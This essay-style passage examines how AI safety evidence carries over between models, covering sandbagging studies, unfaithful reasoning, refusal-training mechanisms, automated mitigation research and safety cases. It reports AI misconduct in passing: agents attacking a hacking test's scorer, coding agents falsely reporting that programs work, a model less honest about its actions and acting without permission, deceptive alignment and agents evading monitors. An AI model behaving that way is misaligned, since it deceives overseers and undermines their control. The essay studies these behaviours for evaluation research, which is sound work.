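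One reply is that a single case can be enough for some claims. A well-documented attack is enough to establish, without a control group, that agents of that kind are capable of it in those conditions. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish such capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies to act in a certain way. Anecdotes are much weaker evidence of a propensity, because they don't show how many agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

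Another reply is that mental vocabulary is a short way of making predictions. Saying that an agent wanted information about the scorer implies that it would have lost interest once it had that information, and researchers could check this. The word "wanted" is then no more mysterious than in chess commentary about a computer. It becomes misleading when a researcher moves from such a prediction to a claim about what the model feels or secretly believes.

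Some of these criticisms don't apply to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody told the agents to reach their goal at all costs and their instructions ruled out the shortcuts they looked for. The investigators also counted behaviours across many transcripts. But the agents that joined late had been reading messages about the attack from hundreds of others, so, like Nim, they may have been repeating what those around them had prompted. A researcher could check this by comparing the reasons these agents gave with what they wrote before seeing the messages.

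### What a reading can support

Careful reading is most useful for working out which concept a measure captures. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. The researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers to questions that might reveal dangerous information. The experiment shows that a model can underperform when told to, but not whether it would do so unprompted. More trials would not answer that question, because they would also measure only instructed underperformance.

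In other experiments they discuss, a hint in the prompt often changed a model's answer, but its written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. Some researchers took the omissions as attempts to deceive, but the figure only measures how often the reasoning mentions the hint, and a model can give an incomplete account without trying to deceive. Similarly, the tags in the Hugging Face study describe the reasons agents wrote down, which may not include everything that influenced them.

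Reading transcripts is also a good source of hypotheses. In the CHIVE experiments, a strong language model given only the transcript judged about three-quarters of causal claims correctly. That is well above chance, but the model was wrong often enough that a plausible reading still needs to be tested by experiment.

Researchers can't learn how common a behaviour is from transcripts chosen because they were interesting. Coders can estimate its frequency from a random sample, but the estimate then depends on which transcripts were sampled as well as on how the coders read them. The 60% figure for the scorer motive describes agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and the agents that began it may have had other reasons.

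To find out whether interest in the scorer caused the attack, researchers would have to change that interest. They could rerun the test in a sealed environment and tell half of the agents exactly how the scorer worked. If those agents stopped looking for outside information while the others continued, this explanation would have much better support. But OpenAI has deactivated the research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, so outsiders would have to run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol or another model, which might have acted for different reasons.

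## When does a result carry over to a new model or setting?

A programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu fed undernourished children and taught their mothers about nutrition, covering rural areas with about nine million people. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there. Bangladesh then modelled a programme on it. Six years later, Save the Children found malnutrition just as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although carers in the areas with it knew more about looking after children.

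*Will this policy work for you?* (Cartwright, 2010) separates three claims that people often confuse. "It works somewhere" means that a policy worked for the people in a study, which a good randomised trial can establish. "It works in general" means that it works across a wide range of circumstances. "It will work for us" means that it will work in one particular place, which is what a decision-maker needs to know. Even a perfect trial is weak evidence for this last claim, because it contains no information about how the new place differs from the one studied.

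### What the treatment needs in order to work

Cartwright writes the outcome for person u as

Y(u) = α(u) + β(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here X is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, α is the person's starting level, and W is the contribution of other causes. The average effect in a trial is the average of β, which depends on support factors, the other conditions that the treatment needs to have any effect. For example, lessons about nutrition cannot help a mother who has no food to give. If the same causal law holds in the study and the new place, the average effect will be equal in both when each combination of support factors is equally common in both; otherwise, the averages would match only by coincidence.

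The planners in Bangladesh knew that lessons alone would not be enough, so they also supplied food. But families often gave the child the programme's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else. The lessons went to mothers, who often didn't control what the family ate. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and a mother who lived with her mother-in-law usually had to defer to her.

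The food and the lessons therefore had different causal roles in the two countries. In Tamil Nadu, the programme's food added to what children already ate, and mothers could act on what they learned. Cartwright suggests that a more abstract principle may hold in both countries: better knowledge improves a child's nutrition when it reaches someone who gives the child extra food, controls what food the family buys and how it is divided, and puts the child first. Teaching mothers and supplying food met these conditions in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh.

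The same argument applies to a steering vector that makes one model refuse more dangerous requests. For it to work in another model, at least four things have to be true:

- The model represents the danger of a request, and not just its topic.
- The vector changes that representation and not something that merely accompanied it in the training examples, such as a preference for the answer "Yes".
- Later layers pass the change on to the reply instead of compensating for it.
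- The strength of the vector suits the size of the new model's activations.

Causal roles can also change between settings. Although the text was identical, Fukui's English safety prompt may have been a different treatment for agents conversing in Japanese than for those conversing in English.

Introducing a treatment can also cause a new problem, even if the treatment still works. Cartwright's *Predicting ‘It Will Work for Us’* describes trials in Tennessee in which smaller classes improved reading scores. California then cut its class sizes almost in half, and scores barely improved. On the usual account, the state suddenly needed twice as many teachers and classrooms, and the quality of both fell. Smaller classes may have helped as much as in Tennessee, with worse teaching cancelling the benefit. Similarly, a safety monitor might do well in a pilot but badly across a whole company if the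 developer replaces the expensive model that read the pilot's transcripts with a cheaper one.

Cartwright calls a reliable contribution of this kind a tendency, and argues that tendencies are the main way to get from "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us". She admits that researchers have no systematic account of how to establish a tendency, which makes her advice hard to follow.

### Reweighting an effect to a new population

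Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the direction of an effect will carry over. According to Cartwright, this is guaranteed if the two populations have the same causal laws and the treatment acts in the same direction in every subgroup whose members are alike in all other causes of the outcome. Steering vectors fail the second condition. In Braun's tests, they had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions, so a different mix of questions could reverse the average effect.

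An evaluator who knows which features change the effect can reweight it to a new population, as in the earlier example of English and Japanese prompts. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim study this problem under the name transportability. In the simplest case,

effect in target = Σ_z (effect in study when Z = z) × (share of target with Z = z)

where Z is the feature, or set of features, that changes the effect. Suppose a technique has these effects on the rate of harmful replies:

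| Type of request | Effect in percentage points | Share of test prompts | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −24 | 70% | 20% |
| Role-play | −6 | 20% | 30% |
| Encoded | +4 | 10% | 50% |

The average effect is −17.6 points in the test and −4.6 in real use. This calculation is valid only if the effect on each type of request is the same in the test and in real use, so Z has to include every feature that both changes the effect and is more common in one than the other. The evaluator must also have measured Z in both. If real use includes a type of request that the test left out, such as requests to an agent with access to a bank account, reweighting cannot estimate the effect on those requests.

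Z must also be something the technique doesn't change. For example, Z can't be whether a model recognises a test if the technique makes recognition more likely.

These conditions are often plausible when a developer keeps the same model and expects a new mix of prompts. They are much harder to meet for a new model. Models differ in architecture, size, training data and many other features, and a study of six models can't show which of these features change the effect. The DoLa results suggest that starting accuracy may matter, but they can't rule out the other features.

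### The extrapolator's circle

A developer who can't measure the relevant features in a new model might argue instead that the model is similar enough to the old ones. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of *Across the Boundaries* by the philosopher Daniel Steel, explains a problem Steel identified with this kind of argument. Toxicologists study rats to learn whether a substance causes cancer in humans, so they need to know that rats and humans respond to it in similar ways. But learning that seems to require knowing how humans respond, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

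Steel's solution is to compare mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, which caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins have more cancer, but that is only a correlation, and a trial would be unethical. Researchers therefore had to find out whether humans were more like rats or mice.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product of the first phase very effectively, while rats and humans did not. That product also caused the same kind of mutation in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore a better guide than the mouse to the poison's effect on humans, and the researchers reached this conclusion without tracing the whole path from exposure to cancer in humans.

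Steel adds that checking a late stage of a process is enough if any important difference at an earlier stage must also appear there. This assumption can fail when a process has several routes to the same result. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned through components they had not penalised, so checking only the penalised components would have missed it.

Trott applies the circle to cognitive scientists who use language models as "model organisms" for studying human thought. He argues that they have debated this use at length but said much less about which conclusions about people it can support. For safety techniques, the system studied and the target are both language models, and the circle often isn't a problem because a developer with access to the new model can run the technique on it. It is still a problem when the new model doesn't exist yet, when its owner doesn't give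 others access, or when the outcome is a dangerous act that no test can safely reproduce.

In the last of these cases, the developer can still compare the earlier stages. Suppose a steering vector is meant to stop an agent from disabling its monitoring. The developer can first check whether the new model's activations separate requests to evade monitoring from ordinary ones, as Braun did with d′, and then check whether the vector changes what the agent does in a harmless simulation. If both results match those from a model in which the vector worked, only the step from simulation to real use remains unverified.

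In *Against external validity*, Reiss (2018) objects that Steel's method needs more knowledge of mechanisms than researchers usually have, even for the system they can study freely. The objection seems to apply to language models too, since even the tiny XOR network has more than 45,000 valid explanations. Steel's method doesn't require a unique explanation, but researchers must know where two models are likely to differ.

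His main complaint is that "external validity" is the wrong way to frame the question. It encourages researchers to establish a result in a convenient system first and worry about the real target afterwards. Both steps can go wrong. If q is the reliability of the study, r the reliability of the step from study to target, and p the reliability of the best direct evidence about the target, the detour is worthwhile only when

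r × q > p

With r = 0.85 and p = 0.7, the study's reliability must be above 0.82. Reiss chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody knows r for a safety technique.

One approach starts with a hypothesis about the target, such as "this training will reduce deception in our deployed assistant", then asks what evidence to expect if it is true and what evidence would rule out other explanations. Studies of other systems can still provide evidence. For instance, every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a new substance causes cancer in humans, we would expect a positive animal test.

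This principle is less informative than it seems. How strongly a positive test supports the hypothesis also depends on how often substances that are harmless to humans cause cancer in animals, which the principle omits. And it generalises from past substances to a new one, so Reiss still has to extrapolate. But his advice about where to start is sound. A developer who can switch a technique on for a random tenth of real conversations will usually learn more about its effect on them by doing so than by running another experiment on a small model.

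### Do models share mechanisms?

Steel's method is more useful if researchers know which stages tend to be the same across models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies. In the second, the replies to imitate began with reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO. These are the changes from the base model, in percentage points:

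| Outcome | Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | Imitation | −7.7 | −14.9 | −15.9 |
| | Imitation with reasoning | −10.2 | −20.5 | −14.6 |
| | ORPO | −33.7 | −55.7 | −32.4 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Imitation | +53.6 | +35.6 | +45.2 |
| | Imitation with reasoning | +36.8 | +0.4 | +6.8 |
| | ORPO | +28.4 | +31.2 | +14.8 |

Every method reduced jailbreaks in every model, and ORPO always reduced them most. But training with reasoning made Llama refuse many more harmless requests, while Gemma's refusals of such requests hardly increased. A program counted these refusals by looking for set phrases, so part of the difference may come from how each model words its replies.

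ORPO's lead may also be partly due to its data. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad replies, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They describe the training data as fixed across methods, which is not quite right.

They then looked for each model's refusal direction, as Yoon and colleagues did before removing it. In all three families, imitation and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that training on reasoning changes how a model refuses, whatever the family. However, the layers where the directions were most similar differed between families.

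Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of a model cause refusals. A transformer's parts include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt and a similar harmless one, copies the activations of one part from one run into the other, and measures how far the model moves towards or away from refusing. The largest effects were in late layers in every case, but the parts responsible varied. In Llama trained by imitation, the most influential part was a single attention head that worked against refusal. In Gemma trained the same way, many parts promoted refusal about equally.

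Nguyen and colleagues consider the two models more similar after training with reasoning, since MLP blocks dominated in both. But the strongest MLP block in Llama promoted refusal (+0.90), while the strongest in Gemma opposed it (−0.44). Strengthening these blocks should therefore make Llama refuse more and Gemma refuse less.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on smaller models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B with PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO, GRPO (which scores each reply against others sampled for the same prompt) and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). At each layer they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations which of two replies people preferred.

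KTO made preferred and rejected replies easiest for probes to tell apart, followed by GRPO, while PPO and SimPO left probe accuracy about the same. DPO and ORPO made the replies harder to tell apart in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. A probe shows only what information the activations contain, and Sinha and colleagues ran no interventions to test whether the models use it.

They also used sparse autoencoders to track one component in each model family. ORPO sharply reduced the component's activity in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, which they take as evidence that the effects of training depend on the architecture. A simpler possibility is that the activity fell because ORPO badly damaged Llama and Qwen. On a general test of conversation scored out of 10, ORPO lowered Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM's only from 4.84 to 4.70. Repeating the analysis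 with ORPO settings that don't harm Llama would help to separate the two explanations.

The three tracked components may also represent unrelated things, because each family had its own autoencoder and the researchers chose a highly active component from each rather than matching components across families. The description of the autoencoders also contains an error, since it gives their size as 4,096 components but the tracked components are numbered 15132, 6910 and 10154.

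*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) draws its evidence from a single pair of models, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Chaudhury copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this shifted the base model towards the reply people preferred in 80 pairs of replies. The middle layers had the largest effects. A regression designed to keep only the most useful predictors kept only layer 8 of the 16 layers.

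That regression is weak support for the paper's title. When neighbouring layers carry similar information, this kind of regression tends to keep one and discard the rest, even if all of them matter. The coefficient for layer 8 was negative (−0.18), so larger differences between the two models at that layer went with smaller gains. The two models may also differ by more than preference training, since Chaudhury attributes the tuned version to supervised fine-tuning in one place and to DPO in another. The abstract limits the conclusion to "at least for some language models", which is still broad for a result from one pair.

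The middle-layer finding does not match the late-layer peaks in the refusal study, although the two studies measured different behaviours in models of different sizes. The three studies suggest that broad patterns, such as the effect of training on reasoning, are more likely to recur than the location of a mechanism. A developer applying a fix to a new model will therefore probably have to search for the relevant layer and components again. This fits Cartwright's point about abstraction. An abstract instruction such as "weaken whatever opposes refusal" might work in both Llama and Gemma, while a specific one such as "switch off this attention head" might work only in Llama. The doubts in the MoSSAIC posts about stable structures are most serious for specific instructions.

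### Predicting the effect in a held-out family

Researchers can also test directly whether a result carries over. They measure a technique's effect in several model families, predict the effect in one family using only data from the others, and compare the prediction with the measured effect. They repeat this for each family. Leaving out a single model is not enough if other models from the same family remain in the data used for the prediction.

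The published refusal results are enough for a small example. The simplest prediction for each family is the average effect in the other two. For training with reasoning, this gives:

| Outcome | Family left out | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | Llama | −17.6 | −10.2 | 7.4 |
| | Gemma | −12.4 | −20.5 | 8.1 |
| | Qwen | −15.4 | −14.6 | 0.8 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Llama | +3.6 | +36.8 | 33.2 |
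| | Gemma | +21.8 | +0.4 | 21.4 |
| | Qwen | +18.6 | +6.8 | 11.8 |

An error is easier to judge next to the error of a cruder guess, such as that the technique will change nothing:

skill = 1 − (average error of the prediction) / (average error of guessing no change)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than the crude guess of zero scores 0. For jailbreaks, the prediction is off by 5.4 points on average and the crude guess by 15.1, so the skill is 0.64. For refusals of harmless requests, the prediction is off by 22.1 points and the crude guess by 14.7, so the skill is −0.51. The benefit of this training was fairly predictable from one family to the next, but for its side effect, guessing zero was more accurate than predicting from the other families.

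Three families are far too few to estimate these scores precisely. Nguyen and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, so the intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

A larger study could test whether features of the new model, such as its score before the technique or how cleanly its activations separate harmful from harmless requests, predict the effect better than the simple average does. If these features improve predictions in families the researchers left out, that is much stronger evidence that they matter than a correlation among the original models. The researchers should record each prediction, with a 95% prediction interval, before they run the technique. They can then check whether the intervals contain the measured effect about 95% of the time.

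If developers would retune the technique for each new model, such a test should allow retuning too, using different prompts from those that measure the final effect. Function vectors succeeded far more often after da Silva and colleagues retuned them, so a test without retuning could greatly underestimate how well a technique carries over. Leaving out the newest model family and predicting its results from older ones is closest to the decision developers face, because their next model will probably differ from past models in ways that past models don't differ from one another.

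### Automated mitigations tried on larger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested carry-over across model size. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on one failure at a time in a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU per attempt. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

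closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would score zero, rather than the 53% an arithmetic mean would give. This favours methods that work on several versions of a problem. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

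For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. They trained each larger model afresh, so the method carried over, not a set of weights or a steering vector.

The researchers chose these methods for their scores on the unseen benchmark, so those scores may slightly overstate how well the methods work. Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations of up to five turns, is a fairer test because the researchers didn't use it to choose the methods. On Petri, the treated models did better than the untreated ones for almost every failure and conversation length, at both model sizes.

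This is good evidence that small models can help develop mitigations for somewhat larger ones. It is weaker evidence about new families, because a size ratio doesn't measure how much two models differ in architecture or training data. The study's materials would make it easy to run a better test of transfer between families. Its ten small-model experiments used five models, from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo families. Trying each of the ten winning methods on the other four models would take 40 training runs, or about 20 hours on one GPU, plus evaluation time. Some combinations would be uninformative because of floor effects.

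One of the methods also depends on a support factor, a model that can be made to give the answers it will be trained on. According to Anthropic, which supported the work through its fellowship programme, 98% of the agents' proposals for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents used activation steering to get these answers, so the same method might produce little training data with a model that responds poorly to steering.

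Other experiments in the project started a new search on each model. One set of agents worked on GLM-4-32B for a week and another on Qwen2.5-72B, and each reduced all ten failures together. In a separate run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. These results suggest that the search procedure carries over to larger models, but they don't show whether a method found for one model works on another.

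For some developers, it may be enough that the search method carries over to new models. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus computing costs. At that price, a developer could search for a new mitigation for each model instead of arguing that an old one will still work.

The developer would still have to extrapolate from the benchmarks to real use, and from the tested model to the model after any later training. Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer who applies a mitigation before such training needs to rerun the safety tests afterwards.

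## How should the three kinds of evidence be combined for a decision?

A developer deciding whether to use a safety technique may have an average effect over several models, an analysis of one failure, and coders' readings of some transcripts. How much each of these is worth depends on the claim the developer needs to make. "It works" can mean at least five things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
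|---|---|---|
| The technique helps on average in these models | Runs with and without it on the same prompts in every model, with a confidence interval | A few striking examples |
| It will help the next model | A prediction interval, correct predictions for model families left out of the data, and a check that the new model has the support factors | A narrow confidence interval for past models |
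| It worked here because of a named cause | An intervention on that cause that changes the effect, with controls that don't | A component's label, or a plausible story |
| The behaviour it reduces is deception | A written definition, coders who work separately, a search for contrary cases, and a test of whether the model had the correct information | A judge model's label |
| It will not fail badly in use | An upper bound on the failure rate in realistic conditions, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and limits on the damage if it does | A good average, or no failures in a short test |

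Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others. Evaluators can easily overlook the claim about deception because the word "deception" is often already in the test's name. Suppose a coding agent reports that its program works, but the program fails its tests. An evaluator could show the program to the same model in a new session and ask whether it works. If the model usually spots the fault, it was at least capable of knowing that its report was false. If it doesn't, the report was probably a mistake, and training against deception would be the wrong remedy.

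### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether comparing outcomes can be enough to establish a cause. Russo and Williamson argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that the health sciences base their causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms and probabilistic dependencies, a view that became known as the Russo–Williamson thesis. In the version in *Taking the Russo-Williamson thesis seriously in the social sciences* (2022), establishing that A causes B requires establishing both that A makes a difference to B and that a mechanism linking them is responsible for the difference.

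Each half of the thesis guards against a common mistake. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, but no mechanism connects the two, and lighters don't cause the cancer. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. A randomised trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

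The main objection is that doctors have established many causes without knowing the mechanism. For about seventy years, they knew that aspirin relieved pain but not how. Some critics conclude that a causal claim needs only one of the two kinds of evidence. Defenders can reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it.

Illari argues in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis is ambiguous about which mechanism it requires evidence of, and how much evidence it requires. She also distinguishes the type of evidence from what it is evidence of. This distinction is useful in studying language models, because a researcher who removes a component and counts how often the model still refuses is comparing outcomes to get evidence about a mechanism.

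The objection seems right about whether a technique helped in the models tested. An operator can run the same model on the same prompts with the technique on and off, which rules out a hidden common cause like smoking in the lighter example. The thesis is better advice about the next model, because a developer who knows how a technique works knows which support factors to look for in that model. But that knowledge has to come from interventions. In the CHIVE tests, tools that only read activations did not improve predictions about what causes a behaviour.

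### Recording context, mechanism and outcome together

The British social scientists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed realist evaluation in the 1990s for social programmes whose results differ from place to place. They wanted evaluators to ask what works for whom and in what circumstances, so an evaluator records each outcome along with the mechanism that produced it and the context in which that mechanism operated.

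One of their examples is closed-circuit television in car parks. A camera can't physically stop a break-in, so it has to work by changing what people do. It might help guards catch thieves, which would matter most where a few prolific thieves commit most of the crime. It might also make drivers feel safer, so that more of them use the car park and their presence deters thieves. That would help little in a commuter car park that is already full but has nobody walking through it for most of the day. The timing of any fall in thefts could help show which mechanism is working. Thefts should fall after arrests if guards are catching prolific thieves, and as more people come and go if busier car parks deter them.

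A conditional average effect records only context and outcome, for example that a technique helps less in Japanese. Adding the mechanism gives evaluators a reason to expect, or not expect, the same result in another model. However, an evaluator can explain almost any result afterwards by finding some feature of the context that fits it. A record of all three is much more convincing if it leads to a correct prediction.

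In July 2026, an evaluator who works on complex social systems proposed applying this approach to alignment research. Evaluators would help an alignment team state its unspoken assumptions about when and why a model's alignment holds, then test them against benchmarks, transcripts and the researchers' informal knowledge. Benchmark scores need such context because agents in the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident could have scored perfectly by stealing the solutions, and the score alone would not have revealed the break-in. The proposal has no results yet, and the evaluator expects difficulties with scale and reproducibility. The extra work would be worthwhile if the records led to better predictions or fixes than conditional averages alone.

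### Why did the sixth model get worse?

In the invented six-model example, a technique changed the rate of a bad behaviour by −30, −25, −20, −15, −10 and +4 percentage points. Suppose the models are coding agents, the behaviour is reporting that a program works when it fails its tests, and the technique is an instruction to check the work before reporting.

The estimated increase of 4 points has a standard error of 3, so the evaluator first repeats the measurement in the sixth model on 2,500 new tasks, with and without the instruction. If the new estimate were close to the average of −16, the sixth model would need no separate explanation. Suppose instead that false reports rise from 40% to 44%. The standard error is about 1.4 points, so the increase is probably real.

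Coders then read 100 randomly chosen transcripts from runs with the instruction and 100 from runs without it. The evaluator hides the system prompt from them, although they may sometimes guess which runs had the instruction. In 20 of the 100 runs with the instruction, the model ran the program's tests, and 4 of those runs ended in a false report. In the other 80, the model only wrote a paragraph saying that it had looked over the code, and 40 of those runs ended in a false report. This suggests that the instruction helps only when the model sees real test results.

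The transcripts can't establish this, because the model may run the tests mainly on easy tasks. The evaluator therefore has software run the tests automatically and show the model the results before it reports. As a control, the software shows unrelated output of the same length. The rates of false reports are:

| What the software shows | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect of the instruction |
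|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 44% | +4 points |
| Test results | 35% | 17% | −18 points |
| Unrelated output | 40% | 43% | +3 points |

Test results are therefore a support factor for the instruction in this model. The evaluator needs the column without the instruction because test results alone might have reduced false reports just as much. If the effect had stayed near +4 in the second row, the hypothesis would have been wrong. If unrelated output had also produced a large fall, the pause before reporting might have mattered more than the test results.

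This explains why the instruction didn't help, but not why it did harm. The model may be treating its own written assurance as evidence that the program works. Using attribution, the evaluator finds a component that is active on these assurances and makes a report of success more likely. When the instruction is present but the component is held at the level it has without the instruction, false reports fall back to 40%. Doing the same to random components leaves them at 44%. This is good evidence that the instruction does its harm through this component. If holding the component steady had changed nothing, the evaluator could still recommend running the tests automatically, but wouldn't know what caused the harm.

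In realist terms, the context is a model that rarely runs tests, the mechanism is that it relies on its own assurance, and the outcome is more false reports.

### From one model to a prediction for the seventh

The evaluator next checks whether the same feature explains the differences between all six models. On separate tasks, a user asks each model whether a program works, and the evaluator counts how often the model runs the tests before answering. The evaluator leaves out the instruction here because it may change how often a model runs tests.

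| Model | Runs the tests when asked | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −30 |
| 2 | 90% | −25 |
| 3 | 50% | −20 |
| 4 | 70% | −15 |
| 5 | 40% | −10 |
| 6 | 20% | +4 |

The correlation is −0.89, so models that run tests more often tend to benefit more. Fitting a straight line reduces the unexplained standard deviation between models from 11.7 points to 5.4.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hypothesis came from the sixth model, which therefore can't be an independent test of it. Among the other five, the correlation is −0.76, and unrelated numbers would produce one at least that strong about 13% of the time. A chance correlation would be more likely if the evaluator had tried many features. Testing 20 irrelevant ones on all six models would give about a 30% chance that at least one correlates as strongly as this feature does across all six. If there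 had been no correlation at all, the explanation might still be right for the sixth model, but it wouldn't help predict others.

A seventh model from a new family offers a better test. Suppose it runs the tests 85% of the time. The fitted line is

predicted effect = 7.8 − 0.41 × (percentage of cases in which the model runs the tests)

which gives −27 points. The 95% prediction interval for the measured effect runs from −47 to −7, compared with −50 to +18 for a prediction based only on the average. Both intervals again treat the six models as independent.

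Before running the seventh model with the instruction, the evaluator publishes the prediction, the set of tasks and the definition of a false report. Each possible result would then change something different:

| Measured effect | What the evaluator should conclude |
|---|---|
| About −27 | The feature is a better guide than before. This result is about 2.6 times as probable under the line as under the plain average, so the evaluator needs more successes before relying on it. |
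| About −10 | The instruction helps this model, but the feature is now doubtful. This result is inside the interval, but about four times as probable under the plain average. |
| Above −7 | The prediction has failed. The evaluator should read this model's transcripts and look for another support factor. |
| Below −47 | The instruction works even better than expected, but the prediction has still failed. |

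The developer of the seventh model can act on the measured effect whether or not the prediction was right. The prediction matters for later models that nobody has tested yet.

The developer may also avoid the need for prediction by changing the technique. If software always runs the tests, it no longer matters how often a model would choose to run them. The instruction would then have a support factor built in, although the evaluator would have to measure the combined technique again in all the models.

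### How much evidence does each decision need?

Choosing what to study next requires the least evidence. One odd transcript or an unconfirmed result from an activation tool can justify an experiment, since a wrong choice wastes only a few days of work. In the example, the model that got worse was the best one to investigate because it revealed a condition that wasn't visible in the successful cases.

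A developer who plans to use a technique in one model and monitor the results mainly needs to know the technique's effect in that model, with test cases weighted to match real use. The developer also needs to check for side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests, and have people confirm a sample of the judge's labels. Knowing the mechanism is useful but optional. If the instruction cuts the first model's false reports from 45% to 15% and staff check 500 random reports a week, their estimate of the rate will have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so they would notice within a week if the rate returned to 45%.

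This works because false reports are common and the developer can usually repair the damage. It wouldn't work for a failure that happens once in a million tasks and does irreversible damage. Monitoring might detect such a failure only after the harm is done, so a developer who relies on a technique as a main safeguard needs strong evidence in advance that the technique will not fail badly. This evidence should include tests in which the model has a reason to get round the safeguard, and should show that good results don't depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

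Developers often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Evidence about mechanisms matters a great deal here because safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.01% of dangerous actions get past both. But if both rely on the model's own account of what it did, half of the actions that get past one might also get past the other. Then 0.5% would get past both, 50 times as many. Measuring each safeguard separately would not reveal this overlap, but analyzing why each one fails might.

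Holding a model back can reasonably require less evidence than relying on it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because, in tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI could decide against releasing the model without knowing the cause, but it would need to know more about the cause to be confident that further training had fixed the problem and not just taught the model to pass the tests.

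### What developers now offer as evidence

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine their evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term for an organised, evidence-backed case that a particular deployment of an AI system would be acceptably safe. A safety case has four parts, which are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the coding agents, the objective might be to keep false reports below 20%, and the scope might be the first model, working on programs that come with tests. The evidence about the other five models would then matter only if the argument depended on it.

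Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures are strong enough to prevent one.
- The system is trustworthy even though it could cause one.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe, an argument meant for much more powerful systems.

The evidence needed for a technique depends on which argument the technique supports. A training method meant to make a model trustworthy has to work when the model is not being observed, while a monitor meant to control an untrustworthy model has to work even when the model tries to evade it. An average effect measured on cooperative models is weak evidence that either will work under those conditions.

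Specialists in safety assurance have doubts about how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for a rethink of their foundations and work through a case study on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. This is a demanding test for a safety case because an aligned model and a deceptive one would both behave well.

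On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training but not deployment, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

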